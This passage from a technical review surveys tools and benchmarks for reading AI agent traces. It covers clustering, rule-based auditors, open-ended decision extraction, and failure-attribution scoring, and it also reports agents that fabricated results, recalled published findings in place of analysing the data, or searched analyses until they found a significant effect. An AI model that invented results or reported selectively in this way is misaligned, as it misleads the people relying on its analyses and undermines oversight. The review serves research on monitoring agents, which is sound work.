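The two search commands differed in little but the path, so a coarse clustering might put them in one state and hide the split. A clustering fine enough to separate them would also separate many searches that have the same outcome. No setting avoids both problems, because text similarity only roughly indicates whether a difference matters.

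### What led to the state

A difference in success rates after a state may have an earlier cause, as with the branches of a flowchart. In the shop's hundred runs, the supervisor accepted 67% of refunds when the agent had searched for a rule on earlier credits and 40% when it had not. These rates alone don't show that agents should always make that search, because the comparison changes when the runs are split by the policy the agent had opened.

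| Policy opened | Searched for a rule on credits | Paid immediately |
|---|---|---|
| "Delivery Terms" | 2 of 10 accepted | 10 of 50 accepted |
| "Customer Promise" | 18 of 20 accepted | 18 of 20 accepted |
| All runs | 20 of 30 accepted | 28 of 70 accepted |

The extra search made no difference for either policy. Runs that had opened "Customer Promise" were more likely to search again, and the supervisor mostly accepted that policy's refunds with or without the extra search. The choice of which document to open seems to have mattered instead, although something earlier, such as the wording of the first query, might explain that as well.

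Real traps have the same problem. TraceGraph's annotators judged 36% of the trap blocks to be exploration rather than dead ends. An agent that is already lost may explore more, in which case exploration would be correlated with failure without causing it. Nian and colleagues therefore call their traps descriptive. Each run's outcome also counts towards the scores of the states it visits, so the link between failed runs and low-scoring states is partly a result of how the scores are calculated.

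Dar found a pattern that could be an implicit decision. Three of the four models called the code vulnerable in 38% of cases when they gave a verdict right after a failed search or read, compared with 47% to 50% otherwise. Dar's explanation is that they treated finding nothing as evidence that the code was safe. The drop occurred only for warnings that were false alarms, so it does not simply reflect a lower share of real flaws among the warnings judged after a failed search or read. But searches may fail more often on code that is easy to dismiss for other reasons. Giving the agent a successful search result in the same run would test this.

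Pooling runs from different agents makes success rates even harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues measured how the share of steps with errors related to success within each combination of model and harness (the program around the model). Fewer errors went with success in 47 combinations and with failure in 48. They suggest that some agents that continue after an error are stuck, while others are repairing their work. Longer runs went with failure in almost every combination, but the strength of this relation varied. The harness explained 64% of that variation and the model family only 10%. A state that looks like a trap in one agent's runs may therefore be harmless in another's, and the shop should recompute its success rates if it changes the harness.

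### Rare choices

Clustering is least suited to choices that few runs make. In the shop's earlier log, four of the 100 runs asked the supervisor which policy applied. With HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size set to five, as in *Divergent Paths*, those four steps could not form a cluster. They would join a larger group or end up in the outlier state with every other unusual step.

David and colleagues treated the three single-answer clusters in the access-control test as negligible, which was reasonable because they wanted to improve the prompt using the two common behaviors. But three answers in 98 is about 300 in ten thousand requests, and a single wrong answer could let an intruder in. A choice that costs 1,000 euros in 1% of runs does as much damage on average as one that costs 20 euros in half of them.

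Lowering the minimum cluster size would keep more rare choices, but also many accidental groups. Reading the outliers separately may be more practical. Dar did something similar by looking at the runs with the least probable sequences of steps. The agents in these runs had looked in unusual places, such as test files and templates, and most had correctly concluded that the code was not used in production.

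## Can a language model read traces and list the decisions in them?

A language model that reads the refund run can detect that the agent paid 12 euros although the customer had already received 5. This error does not show up in the flowchart or the clusters, because the agent's steps look nearly the same whether or not it deducts the credit. A person could find it too, but *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, an overview from the research lab Transluce, reports that one transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

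What a model finds in a trace depends on whether it searches for violations of rules taken from the specification or starts without a list and builds one from the runs. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes checking for rules or failures named in advance as the dominant way of monitoring agents, but implicit decisions are by definition those nobody wrote a rule for.

### Checking traces against rules

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents an auditor called AgentPex. A model first extracts rules, such as "make only one tool call at a time", from the system prompt and tool definitions. For an airline's customer service agent, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its steps. Further model calls then compare each trace with the rules and score it.

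Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 customer service traces from three older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of its 58 runs that had received a perfect benchmark score. Many violations were trivial. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which made up 449 of that model's 723 violations. Others were serious, such as seven cases in which o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity.

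In a small manual check, none of 13 sampled violations was a false alarm, and the extracted rules covered nine of ten sampled passages from the prompts. Auditing a trace cost about two cents.

However, the model is allowed to extract only rules that the source states directly. This is sensible for an auditor, which would otherwise flag agents for breaking invented rules. But it also means that AgentPex would probably find nothing wrong with the refund run, because no stated rule covers the choice of document or the 5 euros.

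One part of AgentPex goes beyond the written rules by having a model predict, for each task, the sequence of tool calls that a good run would contain. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flight reservations but did not look them up again to confirm the cancellation. AgentPex flagged the missing check because the predicted sequence included it. If nothing in the prompt required the check, the agent made an implicit decision to omit it. But another model might have predicted a sequence without the check, so such flags depend partly on which model makes the prediction.

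An analyst could also compare the extracted rules with an open-ended reader's list and cross out the choices that the specification had already settled.

### How ForkSCOPE builds its list

ForkSCOPE, by Balaji and colleagues, is the most fully described open-ended tool for identifying decisions. They applied it to 204 of the soccer analyses by Bertran and colleagues' agents and to 19 by human teams who had studied the same data. For each analysis, ForkSCOPE reads the final script and the written report.

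A model first assigns every line of the script either to a decision or to a type of non-decision, such as loading files, plotting or comments. If the answer leaves out any line, the program rejects it and prompts the model again. This stops the model from listing only the most obvious choices.

However, the guarantee covers lines, and one line can contain several decisions. A command that fits a regression may determine the type of model, the variables it adjusts for and the method for calculating standard errors. Some of these may be defaults that the line doesn't mention. The guarantee also doesn't cover omitted steps, because they have no line in the trace.

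Next, a model divides the report into claims and links them to the code. A decision in the code is silent if no claim refers to it. For instance, a script might drop all players without a skin-tone rating, while the report never mentions them. ForkSCOPE also records cases where the report describes a decision differently from how the code implements it.

At this point almost every decision has its own wording, so ForkSCOPE merges descriptions of the same action into "options". Two descriptions belong together if swapping them would not change what the analysis did. For example, if ratings go up in steps of 0.25, "above 0.5" and "at least 0.75" select the same players. The model keeps descriptions separate in unclear cases, because a wrong merge would make analysts appear to agree when they did not.

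Finally, ForkSCOPE groups the options into forks. The model checks whether a competent analyst could use two options in the same script. If not, the options are rival answers to the same question and belong to one fork. Extra analyses that a script runs as robustness checks don't count, since an analyst may try a rival option there without adopting it. If two options appear together in at least two analyses, the program separates them even if the model grouped them.

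The same test can be tried on the refund runs.

| Two options | Could one run do both? | Same fork? |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct the 5 euros; ignore them | No | Yes |
| Pay 10%; pay 15% | No | Yes |
| Pay 10%; ask the supervisor | Yes | No |
| Open "Delivery Terms"; open "Customer Promise" | Yes | No |

The last row shows a difficulty in applying the test to traces. In 12 of the 100 runs in the shop's log, the agent opened both documents, so opening one does not rule out opening the other. The options that rule each other out are the rates the agent could apply. A finished script mostly contains what the analyst applied, whereas a trace also contains everything the agent looked at.

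ForkSCOPE then repeats its repairs, merging duplicates and splitting mistaken groups, until a round changes no more than 2% of the forks or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. When it cannot resolve a question from the evidence, it passes the question to a person, who can also follow any option back to the lines of code behind it.

### What it found in 223 analyses

ForkSCOPE extracted 3,946 decisions, or about 18 per analysis, and reduced them to 777 options in 317 forks. Only a few analyses reached most of these forks. Balaji and colleagues call 17 forks "pivotal", meaning that at least a quarter of analyses reached them and that the answers differed enough. They measure the second condition by the effective number of options,

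$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of analyses that chose option $i$. Two equally popular options give 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives only 1.22. A pivotal fork needs more than 1.5.

The shares count skipping the fork as another option, so they include analyses that never reached it. This makes some sense, because skipping a step can be a choice, but it also makes the condition easy to meet. Any fork that between a quarter and about 78% of analyses reach will pass, even if all those analyses answer it the same way. Of the 18 forks that at least a quarter of analyses reached, 17 passed. Calling a fork "pivotal" therefore means little more than that many analyses reached it.

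The comparison with an expert list is more informative. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of the eleven decision points on Bertran and colleagues' list. As mentioned earlier, 60% of common decision points were missing from that list, including several that over half of the analyses reached. One choice that open-ended reading found was turning off all the software's warnings. Nobody would put that on a list of statistical decisions, but a suppressed warning could have affected the result.

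The reports were an incomplete record of what the analysts had done. About 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code could be recovered from their reports alone, compared with 53% for the human teams. When a report covered a decision, its description matched the code 92% of the time for the AI analysts and 85% for the human teams.

Only 7% to 9% of decisions were silent, which is compatible with the 64%, probably because it is easier to connect a known decision to a sentence than to recover the decision from that sentence alone. For example, "We adjusted for player characteristics" can be linked to a line that adjusts for height, weight and position, so the choice is not silent. But someone with only the report could not tell which characteristics the analyst had used, so the sentence may be almost as unhelpful to them as no mention at all.

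ForkSCOPE also doesn't check whether the instructions left a choice open. A fork shows that an alternative existed, but someone still has to compare the fork with the specification. The agents had considerable freedom in this case, so the instructions probably did leave most of these choices open.

### Would a second reading give the same list?

Balaji and colleagues ran the whole procedure again without reusing the model's earlier answers. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one run reappeared in the other. The rare forks were much less stable. Even when ForkSCOPE repeated only the final grouping step on the same options, the number of forks varied from about 281 to 317.

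So the common forks are reproducible, but there is no definite total. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that keeping doubtful cases separate also inflates the count. The differences between builds matter most to someone searching for rare decisions, because a fork that appears in only one build could be a real choice that the other build merged into something else, or just an accident of the grouping.

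Agreement between builds also can't rule out shared errors, since both used the same Claude models. Three authors independently judged samples of the results without seeing ForkSCOPE's verdicts. On whether two pieces of code reflected the same choice, two raters agreed 82% of the time and two builds agreed 85% of the time. For all 19 pairs that both builds classified as the same, most raters did too. This suggests that ForkSCOPE merges options about as reliably as people do, though 19 pairs is a small sample and the raters had designed the system.

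They were less satisfied with some of the forks, because several combined the choice of variables with the choice of how to transform them. An analyst could easily make one choice without the other, so treating them as a single question hides part of the variation.

The rate of silent decisions is the least certain result. In one comparison, switching the reader from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet roughly doubled the rate. Balaji and colleagues have not established which model's rate is closer to the truth. The rates may differ because one model more readily links a vague sentence to a specific line of code. Comparing two agents' silent rates would be unwise unless the same model read both agents' traces, and even then that model might understand one agent's writing style better.

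The whole analysis cost $804 for 2,273 model calls, or about $3.60 per script. That is nearly 200 times what AgentPex costs per trace, although AgentPex used a much cheaper model. A scientific study whose conclusion depends on the code can afford that price, but a shop that wants to check every 12-euro refund can't. The shop could analyze a sample of runs to find the decision points, then check the remaining runs for only those decisions.

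### From forks to outcomes

To find out which forks affected the results, Balaji and colleagues trained a regression model to predict each analysis's outcome from the options chosen in it. They used 36 forks, including some rare ones, and tested the predictions on analyses left out of the training data. The choices predicted 29% of the variance in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, but only 8% of the variance in the estimated effect size (on a logarithmic scale).

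They then divided the credit for the prediction among the forks using Shapley values, which average how much each fork adds when combined with different sets of the others. The method for calculating standard errors received the most credit, nearly a quarter of the total for the verdict. This is plausible, because standard errors help determine whether an estimate is statistically significant without changing the estimate. Other influential forks were how to handle players with no skin-tone rating and how to treat the middle skin-tone category.

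But this is a weak basis for calling a choice consequential. Analysts who make one choice tend to make certain others too, so an effect attributed to one fork can come from another. The agents also had different prompts, some of which pushed them to find support for the hypothesis. Such a prompt could affect both which standard errors the agent chose and how readily it declared the hypothesis supported, so part of the apparent effect of the standard errors may come from the prompt.

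The 36 forks also include choices that a search limited to common disagreements would miss. For example, only 22 of the 223 analyses dropped one sensitive variable, but that choice could still greatly affect the results of those 22. A fairly direct way to test the effect of a choice in a script is to change that one option, keep the rest and run the script again.

### What the finished script leaves out

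ForkSCOPE reads finished scripts and reports, so it generally cannot detect what an agent tried and abandoned. Suppose an agent fits ten models, finds a significant effect in one and writes a clean script containing only that one. ForkSCOPE can extract every choice in the script, but it will miss the decision to report this model rather than the other nine, because an agent that planned this model from the start could have produced an identical script.

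This kind of selection can greatly increase the rate of false positives. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which all true effects were zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas an analysis fixed in advance would have produced one about 5% of the time.

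Looking for admissions in the written report would not solve the problem. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search. Yet when Gunsilius and colleagues reran it on different subsamples, it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis gave a significant result. Some agents also corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not make the results valid, because the set of analyses the agents corrected for also depended on the data.

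The analyses that Balaji and colleagues used came with reasoning traces, but ForkSCOPE extracts decisions from the script and the report. Bertran and colleagues had their auditor read complete transcripts, including tool calls and intermediate results, which they considered essential for checking that the reported numbers came from actual computations. In pilot runs, some agents had invented their results, and others had recalled the published findings of the soccer study instead of analyzing the data. The finished report might not reveal either problem. Reading the full transcripts did not help, however, with choices that were missing from their fixed list.

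The refund agent leaves only a trace and a one-sentence message to the customer, with no finished script, so an open-ended reader would have to work through the trace.

### Building categories from whole traces

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program called AutoTraceGT. Grounded theory is a social science method in which researchers label incidents in interviews or field notes, group the labels into categories and keep revising the categories as they read more. They stop when new material no longer leads to new categories, a point known as saturation.

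AutoTraceGT gives these tasks to language models. One model reads a trace in chunks of 50 messages and labels what the agent is doing. Each label is a phrase of two to five words, such as "diagnose environment constraints", and comes with the steps involved and a short quotation as evidence. After every 30 traces, another model groups the labels into categories. A third compares these with the existing categories and adds, merges or splits categories as needed. The process stops once new categories make up less than 20% of the changes in two consecutive rounds. A final model describes how the categories are related.

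Lu and colleagues compared the categories with lists of failure modes that human experts had compiled from the same kinds of tasks. They also tried a simpler method, in which the model read as many traces as it could at once and produced its categories in a single pass.

| Tasks | Human failure modes covered by AutoTraceGT | Covered by the single pass |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 75.0% | 60.0% |
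| GAIA (general questions, often using the web) | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 90.9% | 63.6% |

(AutoTraceGT's percentages don't match whole numbers of the 15, 11 and 10 human categories that the paper lists, so they may be averages or rest on a different count.)

GPT-5 judged which categories matched. Two graduate students checked 100 of these judgments and mostly agreed with them. When they disagreed, it was usually because GPT-5 had rejected a match they would have accepted. The students also reviewed 17 AutoTraceGT categories that had no match in the human lists. They considered all 17 to be real behaviors and agreed that 14 were related to failure, so the human lists were incomplete too.

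One of the additional categories was announcing a new plan and then carrying on as before. A reader who recorded only the announcement would think the agent had decided to change course. Recovering the actual decision requires comparing what the agent wrote with what it did next. AutoTraceGT can do this because it reads both.

The 74% to 91% measures coverage of failure modes, so it doesn't estimate how many implicit decisions AutoTraceGT finds. Many implicit decisions never appear to go wrong. For instance, all four possible refunds pass the shop's automatic check. Coverage of individual traces was also lower in some cases. On GAIA, the categories captured the experts' specific reason for the failure in only 58% of traces.

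AutoTraceGT also has the opposite bias to ForkSCOPE, because it merges categories whenever they seem compatible. On software tasks, the category "edit application errors" absorbed ten proposed categories over ten versions and ended up with 84 examples, ranging from editing the wrong file to breaking the syntax. This grouping may be convenient for a catalog of failures, but it mixes the agent's decision about which file to edit with slips such as syntax errors. When Lu and colleagues stopped favoring merges, they got 26 categories instead of 20.

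The stopping rule also makes rare choices easy to miss. With GPT-5 mini as the reader, AutoTraceGT completed its categories for one customer service dataset after three rounds, having read about 90 of 1,980 traces. A choice that occurs in 1% of runs has a 40% chance of being absent from 90 randomly selected traces. Saturation therefore mostly shows that the common behaviors have stopped producing new categories. Stopping early also keeps the cost low, at $0.74 to $1.91 for a complete set of categories with that model.

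Repeated runs gave similar categories, with a median similarity of 0.93 on a scale where identical sets score 1. But sets from different datasets or models had a median of 0.79, so the scale overstates agreement. The result shows that the categories are broadly stable across runs, but not whether each rare category would reappear.

*Gym-Anything* (2026) reports another open-ended reading, of 2,981 runs by agents operating ordinary software. The reader had no list of categories. It also didn't know whether a run had succeeded, which is useful because a reader who knows that a run failed may interpret an ordinary choice as a mistake. In 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, the agent gave up on the program's graphical interface and switched to the command line or another tool. The switch could well be an implicit decision if the instructions allowed either approach. It could also be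 a reaction to trouble that had already begun, in which case preventing it might not help.

### Searching for a described behavior

Sometimes the analyst already has a question and wants to answer it for each run. Transluce designed its tool Docent for this. As Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains, the user first selects a set of runs, and a language model then reads each transcript separately, looking for a described behavior. Another model call can take all the answers at once and group them. The user can turn the groups into fixed labels for another round of reading.

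For the refunds, the description might be "Did the order record show an earlier credit, and did the agent deduct it?" Docent would put this question to the model once for each of the 100 transcripts. Someone has to think of the question first, but the method then suits value choices, because the model can compare the refund amount with the order record. It also works for omissions, with questions such as "Did the agent notice that two policies were in force without asking which applied?"

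Docent can also select pairs of runs on the same task, one successful and one failed, and have a model describe the main differences. Transluce used this approach to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. If the shop compared a run that paid 12 euros with one that paid 7, the question about the credit would probably come up. If both runs paid 12 euros, the model would have no such difference to notice.

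The tool also includes an agent that investigates a whole collection of runs and writes a report. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the report cites the runs behind each claim. *Transect* (2026) likewise describes a tool that links its account of a long transcript to the original passages. Such links make false claims easier to catch, since a person can check the cited run. They don't help with choices the model overlooked, because there is no claim to check.

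When a user wants to count how often a behavior occurs, the description of that behavior needs to be precise. For example, "ignored the earlier credit" could include runs in which the agent considered the credit and decided it was unrelated. Docent has tools for refining a vague description into a more exact procedure and for collecting human labels to compare with the model's. For a rare behavior, some of the human labels should come from runs in which the model didn't find the behavior, because labeling only its positive answers would reveal false alarms but no misses.

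### Planting decisions

Comparisons with a second build, a human list or human raters cannot show how many decisions a reader missed, because nobody knows how many there were to find. One solution is to put known decisions into the material and count how many the reader recovers. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI agents that study collections of texts, using artificial patterns to show whether an agent had discovered something in the data or was repeating what it had learned in training. The same concern applies to the soccer analyses, since a model may well have learned in training which choices analysts of that famous dataset disagree about.

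The closest existing test measures whether models can find discrepancies between scientific papers and their code. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real discrepancies that other researchers had reported, and had GPT-5 create 543 more by changing the code of real projects. They gave 22 models a paper with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best models found 46.7% of the real ones. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted ones, but it may have had an advantage because it had created them.

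The discrepancies the models reported were mostly correct. A manual check of those that were not in the dataset found that 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were valid. If these results carry over to traces, a model's list of decisions would contain few errors but could omit half of the decisions.

The hardest discrepancies to find were important parts of the code that the paper did not mention, which closely resemble silent decisions. Baumgärtner and Gurevych explain that a paper works like a specification, so a model can look for each of its statements in the code. Code also contains many details that no paper needs to mention, and the model has to work out which are important without a statement to guide it.

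In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore searched in both directions, with some agents starting from the paper and others from the code. On the same dataset, a single GPT-5.4 reader found 58.7% of discrepancies with a precision of 91.5%. A simple team that searched both ways found 75.0%, but its precision was only 74.2%. Some of its false alarms concerned trivial details, such as the set-up of the computing environment, and Liu and colleagues reduced these by adding filtering steps. ForkSCOPE's line-by-line approach also starts from the code, so it should miss fewer unmentioned choices, but it may likewise list many that don't matter.

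A test could use hidden instructions to plant decisions in agent traces. In some refund runs, the agent would be told to deduct earlier credits. In others, it would be told to follow "Customer Promise", or never to contact the supervisor. The model reading the traces would also get the shop's ordinary specification, but not the extra instructions or any reasoning that mentioned them. The test's designers would know which choices to expect and how often each occurred.

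Such a test could measure separately how well a reader finds action choices, value choices and omissions. Planting the same choice in one run, ten runs and fifty runs would show how quickly the reader's performance falls as a choice becomes rarer. Some planted choices, such as the order in which the agent opens the two documents, should have no effect on the refund, to test whether the reader ranks them below choices that do affect it. People would still have to check any other decisions the reader listed, because the agent will also have made some that nobody planted.

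Good results on planted choices would not carry over entirely to ordinary traces, because designers can plant only choices they have thought of, and a reader may find those easier to spot than ones nobody anticipated. But Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that models that did well on planted discrepancies also tended to do well on real ones, with a correlation of 0.94. A planted test could therefore be a good way to choose between readers, even if it overestimates how many choices each would find in ordinary traces.

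## How accurately do language models name the step that decided a failure?

The largest set of measurements of how well models read traces comes from failed runs. In failure attribution, a model reads the trace of a failed run and names the step that decided the outcome. Scores have risen considerably since 2025, but audits in 2026 found that rules that ignore what the agent did can also score well, and experts often disagree about which steps were at fault.

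### The task

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task and introduced a benchmark for it, Who&When. It contains 184 failures by teams of agents that had to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of them, and researchers designed the team behind the other 58 by hand.

Write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step $t$ of a failed run, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it, and adjust everything after it so that the later steps are correct too. Call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. The mistake is decisive if the corrected run succeeds. A run can contain several such mistakes, and the label goes to the earliest:

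$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}$$

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Who&When in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings shared. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, and another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16. Step 16 is the decisive step, although the wrong answer, five shared films instead of six, only appeared at step 19.

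Three experts produced the labels in a total of 84 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The main score is step accuracy, the share of runs in which a model names exactly the labeled step. Agent accuracy requires only the right agent, and a lenient version of step accuracy accepts answers within a few steps of the label.

Labeling only the earliest decisive mistake can hide later ones. Suppose the agent paid a refund of 12 euros, and the shop's supervisor decides it should have been 13, which is 15% minus the earlier 5-euro credit. Opening "Delivery Terms" is then the decisive step, because the definition assumes that everything after the correction goes right. But an agent that opened "Customer Promise" might still have ignored the credit and paid 18. The choice about the credit also affected the amount, but it would get no label.

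Studies also define the decisive step differently, so the same answer can be right on one benchmark and wrong on another. Suppose a second agent has to check each refund and approves the 12 euros. TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), would count the approval as the decisive step, because the checker could still have prevented the failure. The instructions in *SearchAuditor* (2026), which audits search agents, instead place the decisive step where the agent first took the wrong path, even if it could have recovered later.

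### From 2025 to now

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a model find the mistake in a log. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The best step accuracies were 25.5% on the algorithm-built teams and 8.8% on the hand-built one. Random guessing would have scored 12.0% and 4.2%, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026).

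DeFA, a system by Deng and colleagues, correctly named the deciding step in 52.7% of all 184 failures. It first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces their effects, and has a model, GLM-5.2, choose among them. The same model scored 17.9% when it read the whole log at once.

The gap almost disappears with a tolerance of three steps, where DeFA scores 71.7% and the simple reading 68.5%. So the simple method often gets close to the labeled step, and DeFA mainly improves the precision. (The lenient score is a low bar on the algorithm-built teams, though. Their runs average about nine steps, and a window of three steps on either side can cover seven of them.)

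Some newer models do much better without such a system. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report 52.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra on the algorithm-built teams and 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the hand-built one, the best results among the models they prompted directly. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so a single run would change the second figure by 3.6 points.

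TraceElephant contains 220 failures by three agent systems, one of which writes code. Who&When records only what each agent produced, while TraceElephant also records the instructions and messages each agent received. With the full record, an agent that could search the trace named the labeled step in 30.3% of cases. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it did so in only 17%. Chen and colleagues also let the agent rerun the system to check its suspicions, which raised the result to 33.3%. They compared models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so today's best models would probably do better.

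A model can recognize what kind of mistake occurred without finding the step where it occurred. *VERSE* (2026) tested a model on 1,354 traces that each contained one injected fault. The model included the right kind of fault among its candidates in 98.7% of traces and ranked it first in 62.0%, but it named the exact step in only 36.9%. In 22.6% of 208 real failures by coding agents, the model's first choice was a step that a person had flagged, compared with 9.7% for a random choice.

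### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif studied agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. On three groups of failed runs, always choosing the last step as the one that decided the failure was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. This rule beat every method they tested on those groups, including GPT-4o.

They therefore propose subtracting the accuracy of the best rule that looks only at position. The candidates are always naming the first, middle or last step. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the method's step accuracy and $A_{\text{pos}}$ that of the best position rule, the method's "positional lift" is

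$$L = \mathrm{Acc} - A_{\text{pos}}$$

Suppose the shop has 100 failed refund runs of ten steps each, and the labeled step is the last one in 60 of them. Always naming the last step would be right in 60 runs, while random guessing would be right in about 10. A model that names the right step in 55 runs does much better than random guessing, but its lift over always naming the last step is −5 percentage points. If the labels were spread evenly over the ten steps, always naming the same step would be right in about 10 runs, and a model that was right in 55 would have a lift of +45 points.

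Naagarajan and Streif pick the best rule on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average the scores over many such splits. They also test whether the lift could be due to chance, and correct for the number of comparisons when they report several.

On Who&When, no rule that picks a step by its position does very well. Always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of runs by the algorithm-built teams, and always naming the last step is right in 12.1% of runs by the hand-built team. Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to the published accuracies of Zhang and colleagues' best methods and of four later systems (RAFFLES, AgenTracer, CORRECT and CHIEF).

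| System | Teams | Step accuracy | Lift in points | Clear advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Algorithm-built | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, given the task's answer | Algorithm-built | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Algorithm-built | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, not given the answer | Algorithm-built | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best method from 2025 | Algorithm-built | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
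| CHIEF | Hand-built | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Hand-built | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Hand-built | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | Hand-built | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Best method from 2025 | Hand-built | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

Six of the ten results keep a clear advantage, but Naagarajan and Streif could not run most of these systems themselves. None of the methods they ran had a statistically reliable advantage on agent traces after the correction. Two models did have one on mathematical solutions, where they had to find the first wrong step.

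The correction also depends on the choice of position rules. On the algorithm-built teams, always naming the second step is right about 26% of the time, slightly more often than the best method from 2025. The stronger systems still beat this rule comfortably, as does DeFA, which the audit did not cover. Always naming the best fixed step number for each part of Who&When would be right in roughly 22% of all 184 runs, about 31 points below DeFA's 52.7%.

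Position may also explain part of another result. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small models as they read the traces. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the labeled step in 47.6% of runs by the algorithm-built teams, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models hold information that is missing from their answers. This could be true, but only the classifier learned from labeled steps. Since activations can carry information about position, it may have partly learned where the labels tend to fall.

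### Failures without a confirmed decisive step

The last-step rule does so well on τ-bench because most of the agents stopped before finishing the task, typically by handing the customer over to a human without making the change the customer needed. Such a run contains no harmful action, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end.

Naagarajan and Streif checked how many failures had a decisive step in a stricter sense. τ-bench judges success by the final state of a database, so a program could test, after each step of a failed run, whether the correct actions would still produce the right final state. A step is decisive in this sense if success was possible before it and impossible afterwards. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%, contained one. On a small set of 38 such failures, the best position rule was right 44.2% of the time, barely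 more than the 42.5% expected from random guessing. (Both figures are high because many of these runs are very short.)

The other 530 failures could still have had causes. Giving up can be decisive under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because an agent that carried on correctly would have succeeded. But an omission is hard to assign to one step. The refund agent could have asked the supervisor at any point between finding the two policies at line 5 and issuing the refund at line 9. Benchmark designers can choose one of those lines by convention, but a model that names another would then lose points for a reasonable answer.

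Direct evidence shows that the convention affects scores. Naagarajan and Streif told one model, Mistral Small, that the decisive step of an omission was the step where the agent gave up. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one group of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. Without that instruction, it had apparently picked an early cause when the label was at the end.

The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step also varies widely. With the same model, it was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. For GPT-4.1 on a telecom task set, it was 87.4%. For a coding agent, it was 7.6% when "too late" meant that the reference repair no longer made the tests pass, and 52.4% when it meant that the repair no longer fitted the changed files. Benchmarks should report this share because it can depend heavily on the task and the definition of "too late".

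### Errors that stand out from the formatting

Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by injecting an error at a known step. Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, does this by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. DeFA scores 80.3% on 300 of its text traces, which suggests that models are very good at finding errors when the label is reliable. (It identified the kind of error in only 41.0% of them, so here the step was easier to name than the mistake, unlike in the *VERSE* test.)

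But injecting an error can leave clues to its location. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined traces from ALFAgent, one of the eight text-based agent systems in Who&When Pro. In these traces, the steps after the injected error contained no written reasoning. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore found the error in 310 of 311 traces (99.7%), regardless of what the text said. Across all 6,257 text traces in the benchmark, a rule that picked either the last or the second-to-last step, depending on the system, was right 51.4% of the time.

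Xu and Gao then filled in the missing reasoning after the error with plausible text. GPT-4.1's score fell 4.2 points from 58.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell 9.0 points from 57.2%, so these models had not relied much on where the reasoning stopped. Small models trained on the benchmark's labels had scored almost 100%, but they lost between 31 and 99 points. They had mostly learned to spot where the reasoning stopped, which was a quirk of the benchmark.

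Injected errors may also be recognizable from their text. A simple word-counting classifier that scored each step in isolation found the error in all 311 ALFAgent traces and in 95.2% of traces from another system. It could not have compared the error with earlier steps, as someone debugging a run would usually have to. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. The classifier found 65.7% of injected errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural ones.

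The same problem could spoil a test that plants implicit decisions through hidden instructions. If the designers deleted only the reasoning that mentioned the instructions, the gaps would reveal the planted choices. Deleting the reasoning from every step would be safer, as would checking whether a simple classifier can find the planted choices from the text of a single step.

### Do experts agree on one step?

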